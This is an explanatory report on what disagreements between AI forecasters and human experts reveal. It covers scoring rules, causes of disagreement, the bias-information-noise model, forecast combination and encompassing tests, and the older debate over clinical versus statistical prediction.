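# Disagreements between AI forecasters and human experts as a diagnostic signal

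## What does it mean for an AI forecaster and a human expert to disagree?

Judgmental forecasting means putting probabilities on future events, such as an election result, a ceasefire or a central bank's next decision. Its modern study began in the 1980s, when the psychologist Philip Tetlock noticed that highly credentialed analysts held incompatible views of where the cold war was heading. Harford recounts in *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?* (2026) that Tetlock collected checkable predictions from such experts and waited to see which came true. The experts did barely better than chance, but Tetlock's later work described a small group with real skill, whom he called superforecasters.

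An AI forecaster is a language model, or a system that runs on one, that gives probabilities for future events. The human expert may be a subject specialist, a superforecaster, or one of the Pro Forecasters whom the forecasting website Metaculus selects for their track record. When both answer the same question at the same time, the gap between them is the AI's probability minus the human's.

Suppose an expert who follows the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, gives a 70% chance that it will cut its interest rate at its next scheduled meeting. An AI forecaster gives 55%, so the gap is minus 15 percentage points. We can't dismiss the 55% as a machine's mistake, because Harford reports that AI systems do no better or worse than the market on interest-rate decisions.

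### Probabilities, outcomes and scores

About seven in ten of the events that a good forecaster gives a 70% probability should happen. A question resolves when its answer becomes known under rules its writers set in advance. One sample question in Metaculus' *FutureEval Spring Results* was whether OpenAI would file a registration statement for a share offering before March 15, 2026. A question about whether a central bank will lower its interest rate at a meeting resolves Yes (1) if the bank announces a lower rate afterward and No (0) if it does not.

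A base rate is how often events of a given kind happen. If a central bank cut interest rates at four of its last ten meetings, the base rate for a cut is 40%. In a 2025 tournament for AI forecasters, Metaculus found that 80% of the yes-or-no questions resolved No, so a forecaster who knew nothing else would have done well to start near a 20% chance of Yes.

A crowd forecast combines many people's numbers. If five people say 50%, 60%, 65%, 70% and 90%, their median is 65%. A prediction market produces a forecast through trading. If a contract that pays a dollar when the central bank cuts interest rates trades at 62 cents, the implied probability of a cut is about 62%. According to Bloomberg's *Kalshi Fed Forecasts Are as Good as Wall Street’s, Study Says* (2026), three economists found the prediction market Kalshi roughly consistent with professional forecasters on interest-rate decisions.

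Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and how often the events happen. In Metaculus' *Can AI Outpredict Humans?*, a 2024 contest against ten Pro Forecasters, the AI team was poorly calibrated. Events it gave a 29% chance happened 12% of the time. But a forecaster who gives the base rate every time is perfectly calibrated and still can't tell which events are more likely than others. So Metaculus also measured how much higher each side's average forecast was on questions that resolved Yes than on questions that resolved No. The difference was 36 percentage points for the Pros and 21 for the AI team.

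The Brier score combines both qualities in one number. *ForecastBench* (Karger, Chen and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark that compares AI and human forecasters, defines it as the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome. Lower is better, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25. The head-to-head score compares two forecasters by dividing the probability the first gave to what actually happened by the probability the second gave, then taking the natural logarithm and multiplying by 100. A score above zero means the first forecaster did better.

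| Outcome | Expert's Brier score (70%) | AI's Brier score (55%) | AI's head-to-head score against the expert |
|---|---|---|---|
| The bank cuts | 0.09 | 0.20 | 100 × ln(0.55 / 0.70) = −24 |
| The bank does not cut | 0.49 | 0.30 | 100 × ln(0.45 / 0.30) = +41 |

Both scores are proper, which means that forecasters get their best average score by stating what they believe. An expert who believes 70% can expect a Brier score of 0.21 by saying so and a worse score of 0.30 by saying 100%. Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* describes a naive rule without this property, in which a forecaster's score is the probability they gave to what happened. Under that rule, someone who rightly believes a die has a 17% chance of landing on six would expect a higher score by saying 5%. A gap between forecasts made under a proper score is a difference of belief, whereas a commentator who gains from bold calls may say 70%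 and think 60%.

### Why the two numbers differ

Different information is the explanation that comes to mind first. The expert may have spent the morning with bank economists, or the AI may have read a price index that came out an hour ago. Timing alone can produce it. Bright Line Watch's *July 2026 AI forecasts and rationales* (2026) lists expert, crowd and AI probabilities for the same events, but one AI system produced its forecasts on June 16, while the experts had until July 27. Access matters too. De Neufville (2026), in *Tetlock Among the Machines*, describes an AI forecaster that read Ethiopian election results in Amharic, and adds that such systems still fail to open some web pages that any person can read. (He works with the company that makes the system.)

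The better-informed side does not always give the more accurate forecast. Metaculus once asked whether any of its own AI forecasters would reach the top 100 of a quarterly contest in early 2025. The Pros knew that two of them ranked 277th and 299th, and gave a 0.7% chance. The competing AI forecasters failed to find the current rankings and gave an 81% chance. One of Metaculus' forecasters did reach the top 100, according to Metaculus' *Measuring the forecasting accuracy of AI*.

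The two sides may also have the same facts but start from different base rates. The expert looks at the meetings since the bank began lowering rates, finds that it cut at seven in ten of them, and keeps the forecast at 70%. The AI looks at every meeting held when inflation was at its present level and finds cuts at about half. Something similar happened when Metaculus asked whether Elon Musk would attend the 2025 Super Bowl, which he did not. The Pros relied on his attendance in the two previous years and said 78%, while the AI forecasters relied on the absence of any announcement and said 20%.

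An AI forecaster and a human expert may also reason differently from the same facts. Both might read the same weak jobs report, with the expert concluding that the central bank will act to protect employment while the AI gives more weight to stubborn inflation. In 2024 the Pros put a 6% chance on Chinese youth unemployment exceeding 18% in August, because it usually falls after July. The AI forecasters put the chance at 62% because they expected July's jump to last, and the rate did exceed 18%. This disagreement could also be attributed to base rates, since the two causes are hard to separate. Metaculus chose these three questions because the AI side won by a large margin on them, and it diagnosed the causes after it knew the answers, so the questions illustrate each cause but don't show how common it is.

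There is some evidence from economics on which causes of disagreement matter most. Patton and Timmermann (2010), in *Why do forecasters disagree?*, found that forecasts of macroeconomic variables differ most at long horizons, where private information is worth little, and that the differences between forecasters persist. They concluded that the forecasters had different starting beliefs or models, and that differences in information could not explain the pattern. All of those forecasters were human or human-run, but the finding is a reason not to assume at once that the expert at 70% has private information.

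A bias is a consistent error in one direction. The AI team that gave a 29% chance to events that happened 12% of the time had one. The experts whom Bright Line Watch surveys apparently have one too, since it also publishes a version of their forecasts corrected for pessimism. If the expert's past forecasts of rate cuts were ten points too high on average, correcting for that changes 70% to 60% and removes two thirds of the gap.

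Noise is variation with no pattern. An AI asked the same question five times might answer 48%, 52%, 55%, 58% and 62%. Metaculus' in-house AI forecasters run each question five times and submit a combined figure. An expert's noise is harder to measure because the expert remembers the first answer.

Finally, the two may be answering different questions. If the expert takes "a cut this autumn" to run to December and says 70%, while the AI takes it to mean the next meeting and says 55%, both can be right. *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, an Astral Codex Ten post, gives several forecasts of the chance of halving the rate of colds by 2040. Two AI systems said 7% and 8.8%, and a human superforecaster said between 5% and 10%, depending on how one read an ambiguity in the wording. That ambiguity changed the human's answer by up to 5 percentage points, more than the 1.8-point gap between the two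 AI systems.

Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues (2021), in *Bias, Information, Noise*, offer a way to measure some of this, which they illustrate with forecasts of whether two tosses of a fair coin will both land heads. The base rate is 25%. A forecaster who sees the first toss will say 50% if it lands heads and 0% if it lands tails, and that variation is information because it correlates with the outcome. A forecaster who wrongly thinks the coin lands heads 60% of the time will say 36% before seeing any toss, which is bias. A third forecaster, who mistakes an unrelated toss for the first one, will also say 50% or 0%, with the same spread of answers, but here the variation is noise because it has nothing to do with the outcome.

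In their full model an event happens when a hidden quantity *Z*, with variance 1, rises above zero, and each forecaster forms an impression of *Z*:

- bias = the average impression minus the average of *Z*
- information = the covariance of the impression with *Z*
- noise = the variance of the impression minus that covariance

The model works only if forecasters do not know their own bias and noise. If they knew and corrected for them, their forecasts would look exactly like those of an unbiased, noiseless forecaster with less information. The model also measures effects, not causes, so a poorly chosen base rate will show up as bias if it always errs in one direction and mostly as noise otherwise.

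Satopää and colleagues applied the model to a four-year forecasting tournament sponsored by the US intelligence community. Training, teamwork and selecting talented people all improved forecasts mainly by reducing noise, and this was true even of the training meant to remove bias. If the same holds when AI forecasters and human experts disagree, a fair part of any gap between them will be noise, though the pattern may not carry over evenly to machines. *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* (2026) used the same split into bias, information and noise to compare versions of a language model trained with different scoring rules as rewards. The version trained with a Brier reward improved mostly through information, while the one trained with a logarithmic reward had a comparatively large reduction in noise.

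### What one outcome can settle

Suppose the bank does not cut. The AI scores better on both measures, but that doesn't settle which forecast was right, because the AI's 55% and the expert's 70% both allowed for no cut. That outcome had a 45% chance on the AI's forecast and a 30% chance on the expert's, so it favours the AI by 1.5 to 1. An observer who started with even odds on which forecast was the true probability would now favour the AI's by 60–40. A cut would have moved the odds to 56–44 in favour of the expert's.

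Even if 55% is exactly correct, the expert gets the better score whenever the bank cuts, which is 55% of the time. The forecaster comes out ahead only on average, by about five head-to-head points a question, because it gains 41 points when it wins and loses 24 when it doesn't. Metaculus reports a similar result from a real contest in spring 2026, when the Pros beat the AI team on 64% of questions but finished nearly level, since many of the AI team's wins were larger.

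The remedy is to compare the two sides on more questions. If every question had this same pair of forecasts, and one side's probability were always correct, the evidence would reach odds of 20 to 1 after 60 to 65 questions on average. This assumes the questions are independent, which successive meetings of one central bank in one economy are not. A set of questions can also reveal bias. Satopää and colleagues call separating bias from noise on a single event "arguably impossible". Both sides must answer the same questions, because scores depend on how hard the questions are.

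One could score each side against the crowd forecast instead of waiting for the outcome. *Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models* (2025) simulated this choice using events with preset true probabilities. As an estimate of the true probability, the outcome was the least biased but varied most, while the market price at the time of the question varied least but was the most biased. ForecastBench uses the previous day's crowd forecast as a stand-in until a market question resolves. That is reasonable for a running leaderboard, but it counts every departure from the crowd as an error, so it can't show whether the crowd has missed something.

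### Three things to do with a gap

When one forecaster gives an event a 70% chance and the other gives it 55%, a decision-maker can use the forecast from the one with the better record and ignore the other. This is quick, and it is sensible when one has a much better record.

Another option is to average the two forecasts and use 62.5%. Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues (2021), in *Decomposing the Effects of Crowd-Wisdom Aggregators*, found that simple averaging works almost entirely by reducing noise, so it suits gaps that are mostly noise better than other gaps. If the expert has seen a decisive report that the AI could not open, averaging lowers a good forecast by 7.5 points. If the two read the question differently, 62.5% is not a forecast for either reading.

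The remaining option is to ask why the forecasts differ, which the rest of this report covers. This takes longer, and sometimes the difference will turn out to be only noise. But each cause has its own fix, such as giving the AI a report it lacked, clarifying the question's wording, rerunning the forecast, or subtracting a known bias. Some fixes also help with later forecasts, since a bias found on one set of questions can be corrected on the next.

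When one side was clearly better, a disagreement between an AI forecaster and a human expert mostly meant that the weaker side was wrong, and relying on the stronger side sacrificed little accuracy. Now either side may have missed something. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that the best AI team trails the Pros by a statistically insignificant 0.26 points a question, and *TimeSeek* (2026) found that the errors of AI models and markets overlap only in part.

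## When does a disagreement carry information?

Suppose an expert and an AI forecaster have both answered a few hundred questions that have since resolved. For each question, let g be the expert's probability, f the AI's, and y the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if not). The gap is d = f − g and the expert's error is e = g − y. An expert who says 70% has an error of −0.30 if the event happens and +0.70 if it doesn't. Over many such forecasts, the errors average zero if the events happen 70% of the time, and more than zero if they happen less often.

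### Finding the best adjustment

Someone who starts from the expert's forecast can move it part of the way toward the AI's. If λ (lambda) is the fraction of the gap to close, the adjusted forecast is g + λd. Setting λ to 0 ignores the AI, setting it to 1 adopts the AI's forecast outright, and 0.5 averages the two. The best λ is the one that gives the lowest Brier score over the resolved questions. Writing E[ ] for an average over questions, it takes four steps to find:

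1. The error of the adjusted forecast is (g + λd) − y, which equals e + λd.
2. The square of that error is e² + 2λde + λ²d².
3. Averaging over the questions gives the new Brier score, E[e²] + 2λE[de] + λ²E[d²]. Since E[e²] is the expert's own Brier score, the other two terms are the change.
4. The change is lowest where its slope, 2E[de] + 2λE[d²], is zero. That happens at λ* = −E[de] / E[d²], and the Brier score then falls by E[de]² / E[d²].

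Tiwari, Bandaru and Ji (2026) set out this result in *When Do Language Models Add Value?* for a language model whose forecast is paired with one from a market, a crowd or a statistical model. The idea of weighting two forecasts is much older. In *Forecast combinations*, Wang, Hyndman and colleagues (2022) credit a 1969 paper by Bates and Granger with popularizing it.

The sign of λ* depends on E[de], the average product of gap and error. If the AI tends to be below the expert when the expert is too high, and above when the expert is too low, E[de] is negative and the best adjustment is toward the AI. If the gaps have no relation to the errors, E[de] is zero and the expert's forecast is best left unchanged.

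So the size of a gap shows nothing by itself. Imagine an expert who reads a confidential report before every central bank meeting and then gives either 90% or 10% for a rate cut, and suppose the bank does cut nine times in ten after the high forecasts and one time in ten after the low ones. An AI forecaster without the report gives 50% every time. Every gap is 40 points wide, yet λ* is zero, because the expert's errors average zero after both kinds of forecast. Now imagine an expert who always says 70%, an AI that always gives 68%, and events that happen 60% of the time. The gap is only two points, but it always points the right way, so λ* is 5 and the Brier score falls by 0.01. (Nobody should apply a λ of 5 in practice. It would turn an expert's 50% and an AI's 30% into minus 50%, and Tiwari and colleagues trim such results to lie between 0 and 1.)

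### The same gap with four different answers

Suppose the expert who gave 70% for a rate cut gives 70% on every question, and the AI gives 55% on every question. The gap is always −0.15, so E[d²] is 0.0225. If the events happen 60% of the time, the expert's average error is 0.10 and E[de] is −0.015. Then λ* = −E[de]/E[d²] = 0.67, which moves the forecast from 70% to 60% and lowers the Brier score by 0.01. The same calculation gives the other rows.

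| Events happen | Expert's Brier score (70%) | AI's Brier score (55%) | λ* | Adjusted forecast | Adjusted Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% of the time | 0.25 | 0.2425 | 0.67 | 60% | 0.24 |
| 65% of the time | 0.23 | 0.2375 | 0.33 | 65% | 0.2275 |
| 70% of the time | 0.21 | 0.2325 | 0 | 70% | 0.21 |
| 75% of the time | 0.19 | 0.2275 | −0.33 | 75% | 0.1875 |

In the 65% row, the AI is the worse forecaster, yet the expert should still move a third of the way toward its forecast. Tiwari and colleagues distinguish replacement advantage from combination value. Replacement advantage is the amount by which the AI's Brier score beats the expert's, and it shows which forecaster to use if only one forecast is available. Combination value is the improvement from the best adjustment, E[de]² / E[d²]. In the 65% row, the AI's replacement advantage is −0.0075 and its combination value is +0.0025.

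Step 3 implies that moving the expert's forecast a fraction λ of the way to the AI's lowers the Brier score whenever λ is between zero and twice λ*. Adopting the AI's forecast outright therefore helps only if λ* is above 0.5, while averaging the two forecasts helps if λ* is above 0.25. An AI with a λ* between 0 and 0.5 is less accurate than the expert but can still improve the expert's forecast. This seems to be common. Tiwari and colleagues found it on nearly 5,000 questions, and *AIA Forecaster* (2025), a technical report, describes an AI forecasting system that was modestly less accurate than prices in heavily traded prediction markets. When its developers fitted the best mix of the two, the AI received about a third of the weight and the mix was more accurate than either alone.

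In the 75% row, the expert should move from 70% up to 75%, away from the AI's forecast. This could happen if the expert already knew about the stubborn inflation behind the AI's low forecast and had adjusted too much for it. A gap can then be informative even though the AI is wrong about the direction.

Effects in different kinds of question can also cancel out. Suppose half the questions are about interest rates, where events happen 65% of the time, and half are about elections, where they happen 75% of the time. If an analyst pools all the questions, events happen 70% of the time and λ* is zero, so the gaps appear to carry no information. Handling each kind separately recovers the 0.0025 in both rows. Tiwari and colleagues prove that, in general, the gain from separate adjustments is the average over kinds of E[d²] × (λ* for that kind − λ* for the whole set)². The analyst has to know each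 question's kind when making the forecast, and has to estimate each λ* from fewer questions.

### An expert who only needs recalibrating

In every row of the table, the adjusted forecast equals the rate at which the events happen, but an analyst could make the same adjustment without the AI. An analyst who noticed that the expert's 70% forecasts came true 60% of the time could read "70%" as 60% and gain the same 0.01. Since the AI's forecast never varies, it can't help distinguish one question from another.

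An AI with no information about the events can pass the λ* test. Suppose an overconfident expert says 90% for events that happen 80% of the time and 10% for events that happen 20% of the time, while the AI says 50% for everything. The best adjustment moves the expert's forecasts a quarter of the way toward the AI's, which improves the Brier score from 0.17 to 0.16. Any fixed number near 50% would do the same, because the adjustment only makes the expert's forecasts less extreme.

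A fair test therefore has to compare the combination with a recalibrated expert. Tiwari and colleagues do this with their market and crowd forecasts, fitting each correction only on questions that had resolved by the time of the forecast.

The following case would pass the comparison. The expert says 70% on every question, and the events happen 70% of the time, so there is nothing to recalibrate. The AI gives 55% on half of the questions and 85% on the other half, but events happen 65% of the time in the low group and 75% in the high group. The AI's forecasts exaggerate the difference between the groups, and their Brier score of 0.2175 is worse than the expert's 0.21. They still reflect a real difference that the expert missed. λ* is 0.33, so the combined forecasts become 65% and 75%, and the Brier score falls to 0.2075.

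### Bias, information and noise

Even a gain that survives recalibration doesn't necessarily mean that the AI knows something the expert doesn't. The coin game that Satopää and colleagues use to explain their bias, information and noise (BIN) model illustrates this. An expert forecasting whether two tosses will both land heads hears two results, only one of which comes from those tosses, and says 100% if both results are heads and 0% otherwise. These forecasts have a variance of 0.1875. Their covariance with the outcome, 0.0625, is the information in them, and the remaining 0.125 is noise.

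Suppose an AI forecaster sees only the toss that counts, and gives 50% after a head and 0% after a tail. It has the same information as the expert, 0.0625, but no noise. Its Brier score is 0.125 against the expert's 0.25, and λ* is 1. Recalibrating the expert's forecasts, by reading 100% as 50% and 0% as 17%, lowers the expert's score to 0.167. This recovers two-thirds of the difference because noise makes forecasts too extreme, as overconfidence does. Recovering the last third requires the AI, which has no new facts but ignores the irrelevant toss.

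Noise in the expert's forecasts raises λ*, because a random upward slip raises the expert's error and lowers the gap by the same amount. Noise in the AI's forecasts widens the gaps but is unrelated to the expert's errors, so it lowers λ*. If the AI's forecasts in the example with 55% and 85% randomly moved 10 points up or down, λ* would fall from 0.33 to 0.23 and the gain from 0.0025 to 0.0017. Information that only the AI has raises λ*, while information that only the expert has lowers it. A bias that both share doesn't show up in the gap. For example, there is no gap if the expert and the AI both give 70% to events that happen 60% of the time.

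Satopää and colleagues compare two groups of forecasters on the same questions and estimate the levels of bias, information and noise that best fit the recorded forecasts and outcomes. Improving one component changes how much the others matter, so the researchers average each component's effect over all six orders in which the three could improve.

In their tournament data, on forecasts made 30 days before a question resolved, superforecasters scored 0.60 for information (1 would be omniscience) and untrained individuals scored 0.32. The difference in noise was larger, at 0.28 for superforecasters and 1.02 for untrained individuals. Removing all the noise would have cut the less skilled groups' Brier scores by about half, while either removing the bias or completing their information would have cut the scores by roughly a quarter.

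The BIN model treats the members of each group as interchangeable and estimates the group's average bias, information and noise, so it suits a panel of experts better than a single named person. Repeated runs of one AI forecaster can serve as a group, as in *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting*, where each model answered every question five times. The versions trained with Brier and logarithmic rewards had different mixtures of bias, information and noise but nearly equal Brier scores, 0.1648 and 0.1653. An expert's disagreements with those two versions could therefore mean different things even though the versions are about equally accurate.

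### Testing whether one forecast adds anything

Economists have a standard test for whether a second forecast adds useful information to the first. *Tests for Forecast Encompassing* (Harvey, Leybourne and Newbold, 1998) defines one forecast as encompassing another if the best weighted average of the two gives the first all the weight. If the expert's forecasts encompass the AI's, then λ*, the AI's weight in that average, is zero.

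Clements and Harvey (2006), in *Forecast Encompassing Tests and Probability Forecasts*, adapt the test to probabilities. They fit the equation

y = α + β₁g + β₂f

to the resolved questions and ask whether β₂, the weight on the second forecast, is above zero. The λ formula is a restricted version of this equation with no α and with the two weights forced to add up to 1. Adding α removes an expert's constant bias. Freeing the weights also deals with overconfidence. For the expert who says 90% and 10% when the truth is 80% and 20%, the equation fits perfectly with a β₁ of 0.75 and an α of 0.125, and the AI's constant 50% has nothing left to explain.

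Clements and Harvey recommend the unrestricted version for this reason. They calculated that when the first forecast makes poor use of its own evidence, as judgmental forecasts may do, the restricted versions could give the second forecast a nonzero weight even when it added nothing. The unrestricted version still corrects the expert's forecasts only along a straight line, so forecasts that go wrong only at the extremes would need a more flexible recalibration first.

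One way to run the test is to fit the straight line that best predicts the outcomes from the expert's forecasts and keep the residuals, the part of each outcome that the line fails to predict. The analyst then fits a second line that predicts the AI's forecasts from the expert's, and keeps those residuals too. The test statistic is the average product of the two residuals across questions, divided by its standard error. A clearly positive value means that events happened more often than the expert's forecasts implied on questions where the AI's forecast was unusually high given the expert's. Tests of this kind usually look only for a positive weight, so they would miss a case like the 75% row, where the expert's forecast improves by moving away from the AI's.

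The test has to run in both directions, because the expert's forecast may add information to the AI's whether or not the AI's adds any to the expert's. Clements and Harvey's example compares human economists, who answer a regular survey on the chance that US output will decline, with a formula that predicts recessions from the yield curve. The yield curve here is the difference between ten-year and three-month interest rates.

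| Forecast A | Forecast B | Horizon | Does B add to A? | Does A add to B? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Survey average | Yield-curve formula | Next quarter | Yes | Yes |
| Survey average | Yield-curve formula | Four quarters ahead | Yes | No |
| Individual economist | Survey average | Next quarter | Yes, with one exception | No, with one exception |
| Individual economist | Survey average | Four quarters ahead | No | No |

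For the next quarter, the economists' forecasts and the formula's forecasts each contained useful information that the other lacked. For a year ahead, the survey added nothing useful to the formula's forecasts. When neither set of forecasts adds to the other, this suggests that they carry much the same information, though there could also be too few forecasts to detect a difference.

More recent work uses the same reasoning. *At-Risk Transformation for U.S. Recession Prediction* (2026) replaces the straight line with a curve that stays between 0 and 1, and finds that benchmark forecasts added nothing to its own forecasts. On ForecastBench, the system in *AIA Forecaster* was more accurate than the market, and the market price added nothing to the system's forecasts.

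### When past errors stop predicting future ones

All of these methods estimate something from resolved questions and apply it to an open one. They work if the expert and the AI keep making the kinds of errors they made on the resolved questions. Wang and colleagues give the classical conditions for Bates and Granger's weights, which are that both forecasts are unbiased and the variance of their errors does not change over time.

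Using λ when the right value is λ* raises the Brier score by E[d²] × (λ − λ*)² above the best possible. Suppose an analyst has learned to close a third of a 15-point gap, which improved the score by 0.0025 per question. If the expert then improves until λ* is zero, the same rule worsens the score by 0.0025 per question. An AI forecaster can change just as much, and more suddenly, when its developers switch to a new language model.

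Errors may also change within a single question. Satopää and colleagues found that superforecasters had little bias a month before a question closed but became more biased than ordinary trained teams about ten days before the end. They suspect that the best forecasters were trying to finish first. Cutting a 5% forecast to 0.5% improves the score slightly almost every time but worsens it a lot in the rare case that the event happens. An adjustment estimated from forecasts made a month ahead would miss this later bias.

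An analyst's λ* also depends a good deal on luck when it is estimated from only 30 resolved questions. This is one reason that weights fitted to past errors generally don't beat a simple average, although they should, which economists call the forecast combination puzzle. *Solving the Forecast Combination Puzzle* (2023) finds that two sets of weights on the same forecasts have to be surprisingly far apart before the difference between them is meaningful. In the 65% row, averaging scores only 0.0006 worse than the ideal λ*. Tiwari and colleagues compromise by giving the estimate for one kind of question a weight of n / (n + 50), where n is the number of resolved questions of that kind, and giving the estimate from all questions the remaining weight. Even so, the gain on their later set of questions was too uncertain to distinguish from zero.

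Wang and colleagues point out that instability is also a reason to combine forecasts. If the world changes abruptly, forecasts that adapt at different speeds will not all fail together, so a mixture is safer than the forecast with the best record. This favours keeping some weight on both the expert and the AI even when one has a much better record.

The record may be misleading if the AI made its forecasts after the events. Tiwari and colleagues generated forecasts this way, using models whose training data ended at least 31 days before each forecast date and giving them only the question, its resolution rules and the date. They acknowledge they can't rule out that some outcomes were in the training data anyway. If they were, the gaps between the AI's and the expert's forecasts would have lined up with the expert's errors partly because the AI had seen the answers, and λ* would be too high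 for any question that is still open.

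## Who was right when clinicians and statistical formulas differed?

In 1928 the Illinois parole board published a study by the sociologist Ernest Burgess, who had collected 21 facts about each of 3,000 parolees, such as age, type of crime and number of previous offences. To predict who would succeed on parole, Burgess counted how many of a parolee's facts expert opinion considered favourable. Three prison psychiatrists also made predictions. Grove and Meehl (1996), in *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures*, believe this was the first comparison of its kind. The psychiatrists were slightly better than the count at predicting success and much worse at predicting failure, and they left a sizeable fraction of cases undecided.

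By the early 1950s, about 20 studies had compared clinicians' forecasts with those of statistical formulas, mostly in psychology and criminal justice. The psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed them in a 1954 book, *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction*. In this literature, a "clinician" is anyone who forecasts by judgment, including parole officers and college counsellors as well as doctors.

### Two ways to combine the same facts

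Meehl distinguished the kind of data a forecast uses from the method of combining them. In clinical combination, a person reaches a conclusion by thinking about the evidence and perhaps discussing it with colleagues. In mechanical combination, a fixed rule such as an equation, a table or a count of points turns the evidence into a prediction, so the same evidence always produces the same prediction.

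Either method can use either kind of data. A psychologist can interpret a set of test scores informally, and a formula can include a psychiatrist's impression of a patient once somebody writes it down as a rating. A 1941 scale for predicting how people with schizophrenia would respond to electroshock therapy consisted of 30 such ratings, some of them highly interpretive. The researcher who built it, Wittman, set the weights by judgment from earlier studies. Grove and Meehl reproduce the results:

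| Outcome of treatment | Scale correct | Psychiatrists correct | Scale's lead (points) | Patients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remission | 90% | 52% | 38 | 56 |
| Much improved | 86% | 41% | 45 | 66 |
| Improved | 75% | 36% | 39 | 51 |
| Slightly improved | 46% | 34% | 12 | 31 |
| Unimproved | 85% | 49% | 36 | 139 |

Across all 343 patients, the scale was right about 81% of the time and the psychiatrists about 45%. Grove and Meehl think the psychiatrists' figures were probably inflated because the hospital's own therapy staff judged the outcomes. The scale used the same sort of impressions that the psychiatrists used in their daily work, so its advantage must have come largely from how it combined them.

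A comparison is fair only if both methods predict the same cases. If clinicians can skip the patients they find hardest, as the Illinois psychiatrists did, they will look more accurate than a formula that has to predict everyone. Grove and Meehl excluded from their literature review any study in which the clinicians and the formula made predictions about different people.

They also required the formula to use only information the clinician also had. In most of the studies the clinician had more. In a 1943 study by Sarbin, for example, college counsellors predicted first-year grades from an aptitude test, high-school grades, several further tests, an eight-page form about the student's life and an interview. The equation used only the aptitude test and the high-school grades. The counsellors did about as well as the equation for women and significantly worse for men. Extra information can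 only favour the clinicians, so it can't explain why they did worse.

Some clinicians objected that there was no need to compare clinical judgment with formulas because they used both. Grove and Meehl answered that the two often disagree about a particular person. If an equation predicts that an applicant will do well in dental school and the dean's committee predicts the opposite, the school can't both admit and reject the applicant. This answer works well for admissions but less well for forecasts, because anyone can take a weighted average of two probabilities.

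### What the reviews found

In Meehl's 1954 review, the statistical method equalled or beat the clinicians in every study but one, and that exception turned out to rest on a statistical error and should have counted as a tie. Robyn Dawes, David Faust and Meehl returned to the question in a 1989 *Science* article, *Clinical versus Actuarial Judgment* ("actuarial" here means based on recorded frequencies, like an insurer's tables). By then there were nearly 100 comparative studies in the social sciences, and in almost all of them the formula did as well as the clinicians or better.

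In one of the article's examples, Lewis Goldberg asked 29 judges to tell neurotic from psychotic patients by their scores on a standard personality questionnaire. A simple rule, which added three of the scores and subtracted two others, was right about 70% of the time for 861 patients. The judges averaged 62%, and the best of them reached 67%. In another example, pathologists examined biopsies from patients with Hodgkin's disease and rated several features of the tissue, then the overall severity. Their overall ratings had almost no relation to how long the patients lived, but a formula that used their ratings of the separate features did predict survival, so the pathologists had rated useful features but combined them poorly.

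The largest review is a meta-analysis, a statistical summary of many studies, which William Grove, David Zald and colleagues published in full in 2000. Grove and Meehl had described the main results four years earlier. It covers 136 studies with 617 comparisons of predictions about health or human behaviour, including diagnosis, parole violation, success in training and business bankruptcy. Some of the clinicians had no relevant experience, and others were medical specialists with many years of it. The formulas ranged from a cut-off on a single variable to early pattern-recognition programs.

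Some studies reported correlations and others the percentage of correct predictions, so the researchers converted all the results to a common scale, on which zero means equal accuracy. They counted a study as favoring the formula or the clinicians if its median difference was at least 0.1. A study in which the formula was right 60% of the time and the clinicians 50% would just meet that threshold.

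| Result | Studies | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Formula better | 64 | 47% |
| About equal | 64 | 47% |
| Clinicians better | 8 | 6% |

The average advantage was 0.12 on this scale, which the 2000 article describes as formulas being about 10% more accurate. Other ways of counting put formulas ahead in 33% to 47% of the studies and clinicians ahead in 6% to 16%. The formulas' advantage held across types of task and judge. Clinicians with more experience or training did no better against the formulas than other clinicians.

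Grove and Meehl hoped to find areas in which clinicians did better than formulas, but the eight studies that clinicians won had nothing obvious in common. They thought these results were more plausibly a mixture of chance and the clinicians' extra information than evidence that judgment is better in a few unusual settings. Unlike a win by chance, a win through extra information reflects a real advantage in that case, even if judgment was not the source of it.

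These figures all describe accuracy over every case, including the many on which the clinician and the formula agreed. When two yes-or-no predictions disagree, exactly one is right. Suppose the formula is right for 60 of 100 people, the clinician is right for 50, and they disagree on 30. The formula is then right in 20 of the disagreements and the clinician in 10. If they disagree on 40 people, the split is 25 to 15. So even in a study that clearly favors the formula, the clinician could be right in a third or more of the disagreements, and in a tied study each is right in half of them. The clinician's correct calls in these cases are useful only if they can be identified before the outcome is known.

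### The man with the broken leg

Meehl's example of when to override a formula became the best-known part of the debate. A formula gives a high probability that a certain man will go to the cinema tonight, because he goes nearly every week. Meehl thought that an observer who knows the man broke his leg this morning should drop the formula's prediction. A formula can use only the facts its designers included, and they would have had no reason to include an event that almost never occurs in their data.

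Meehl later argued that few clinical exceptions resemble the broken leg. Anyone can check whether a leg is broken, and a broken leg almost always keeps a man at home, whatever his personality. Everyone knows this from experience, without relying on a disputed theory. A therapist who overrules a formula because a patient shows "hidden hostility" relies on something that is hard to observe and has an uncertain connection with the outcome. In a 1957 essay on when to use our heads instead of the formula, Meehl advised overruling the formula very seldom unless the case is as clear as a broken leg.

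The argument depends on how many false exceptions clinicians see for each real one, as a made-up example shows. Suppose a formula is right about 700 people in 1,000, and 20 of its 300 errors are broken-leg cases. A clinician who reverses only those 20 predictions raises the number of correct ones to 720. Another clinician reverses the same 20 but also reverses 80 others that are not real exceptions. The formula was right in about 57 of those 80 cases and wrong in about 23, so reversing them loses about 34 correct predictions and lowers the total to about 686. With about 47 false exceptions, the clinician would only match the formula. Clinicians can therefore see more false exceptions than real ones and still do better than the formula, provided that every real exception is as certain as a broken leg.

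Dawes, Faust and Meehl concluded from the studies available in 1989 that clinicians who were free to override a formula found too many exceptions to it, and that their wrong changes outnumbered their right ones. Dawes and his colleagues allowed that more cautious clinicians might gain an advantage, but said that nobody had studied this adequately.

One example is the diagnosis of progressive brain damage from test results. A rule developed on one set of patients was right for 83% of new patients. Given the same data, inexperienced clinicians were right for 63% and experienced ones for 58%. When the researchers also showed them the rule's conclusions, the inexperienced clinicians improved to 68% and the experienced ones to 75%. Both groups would have done better by accepting every conclusion, and they seem to have improved only to the extent that they relied on the rule.

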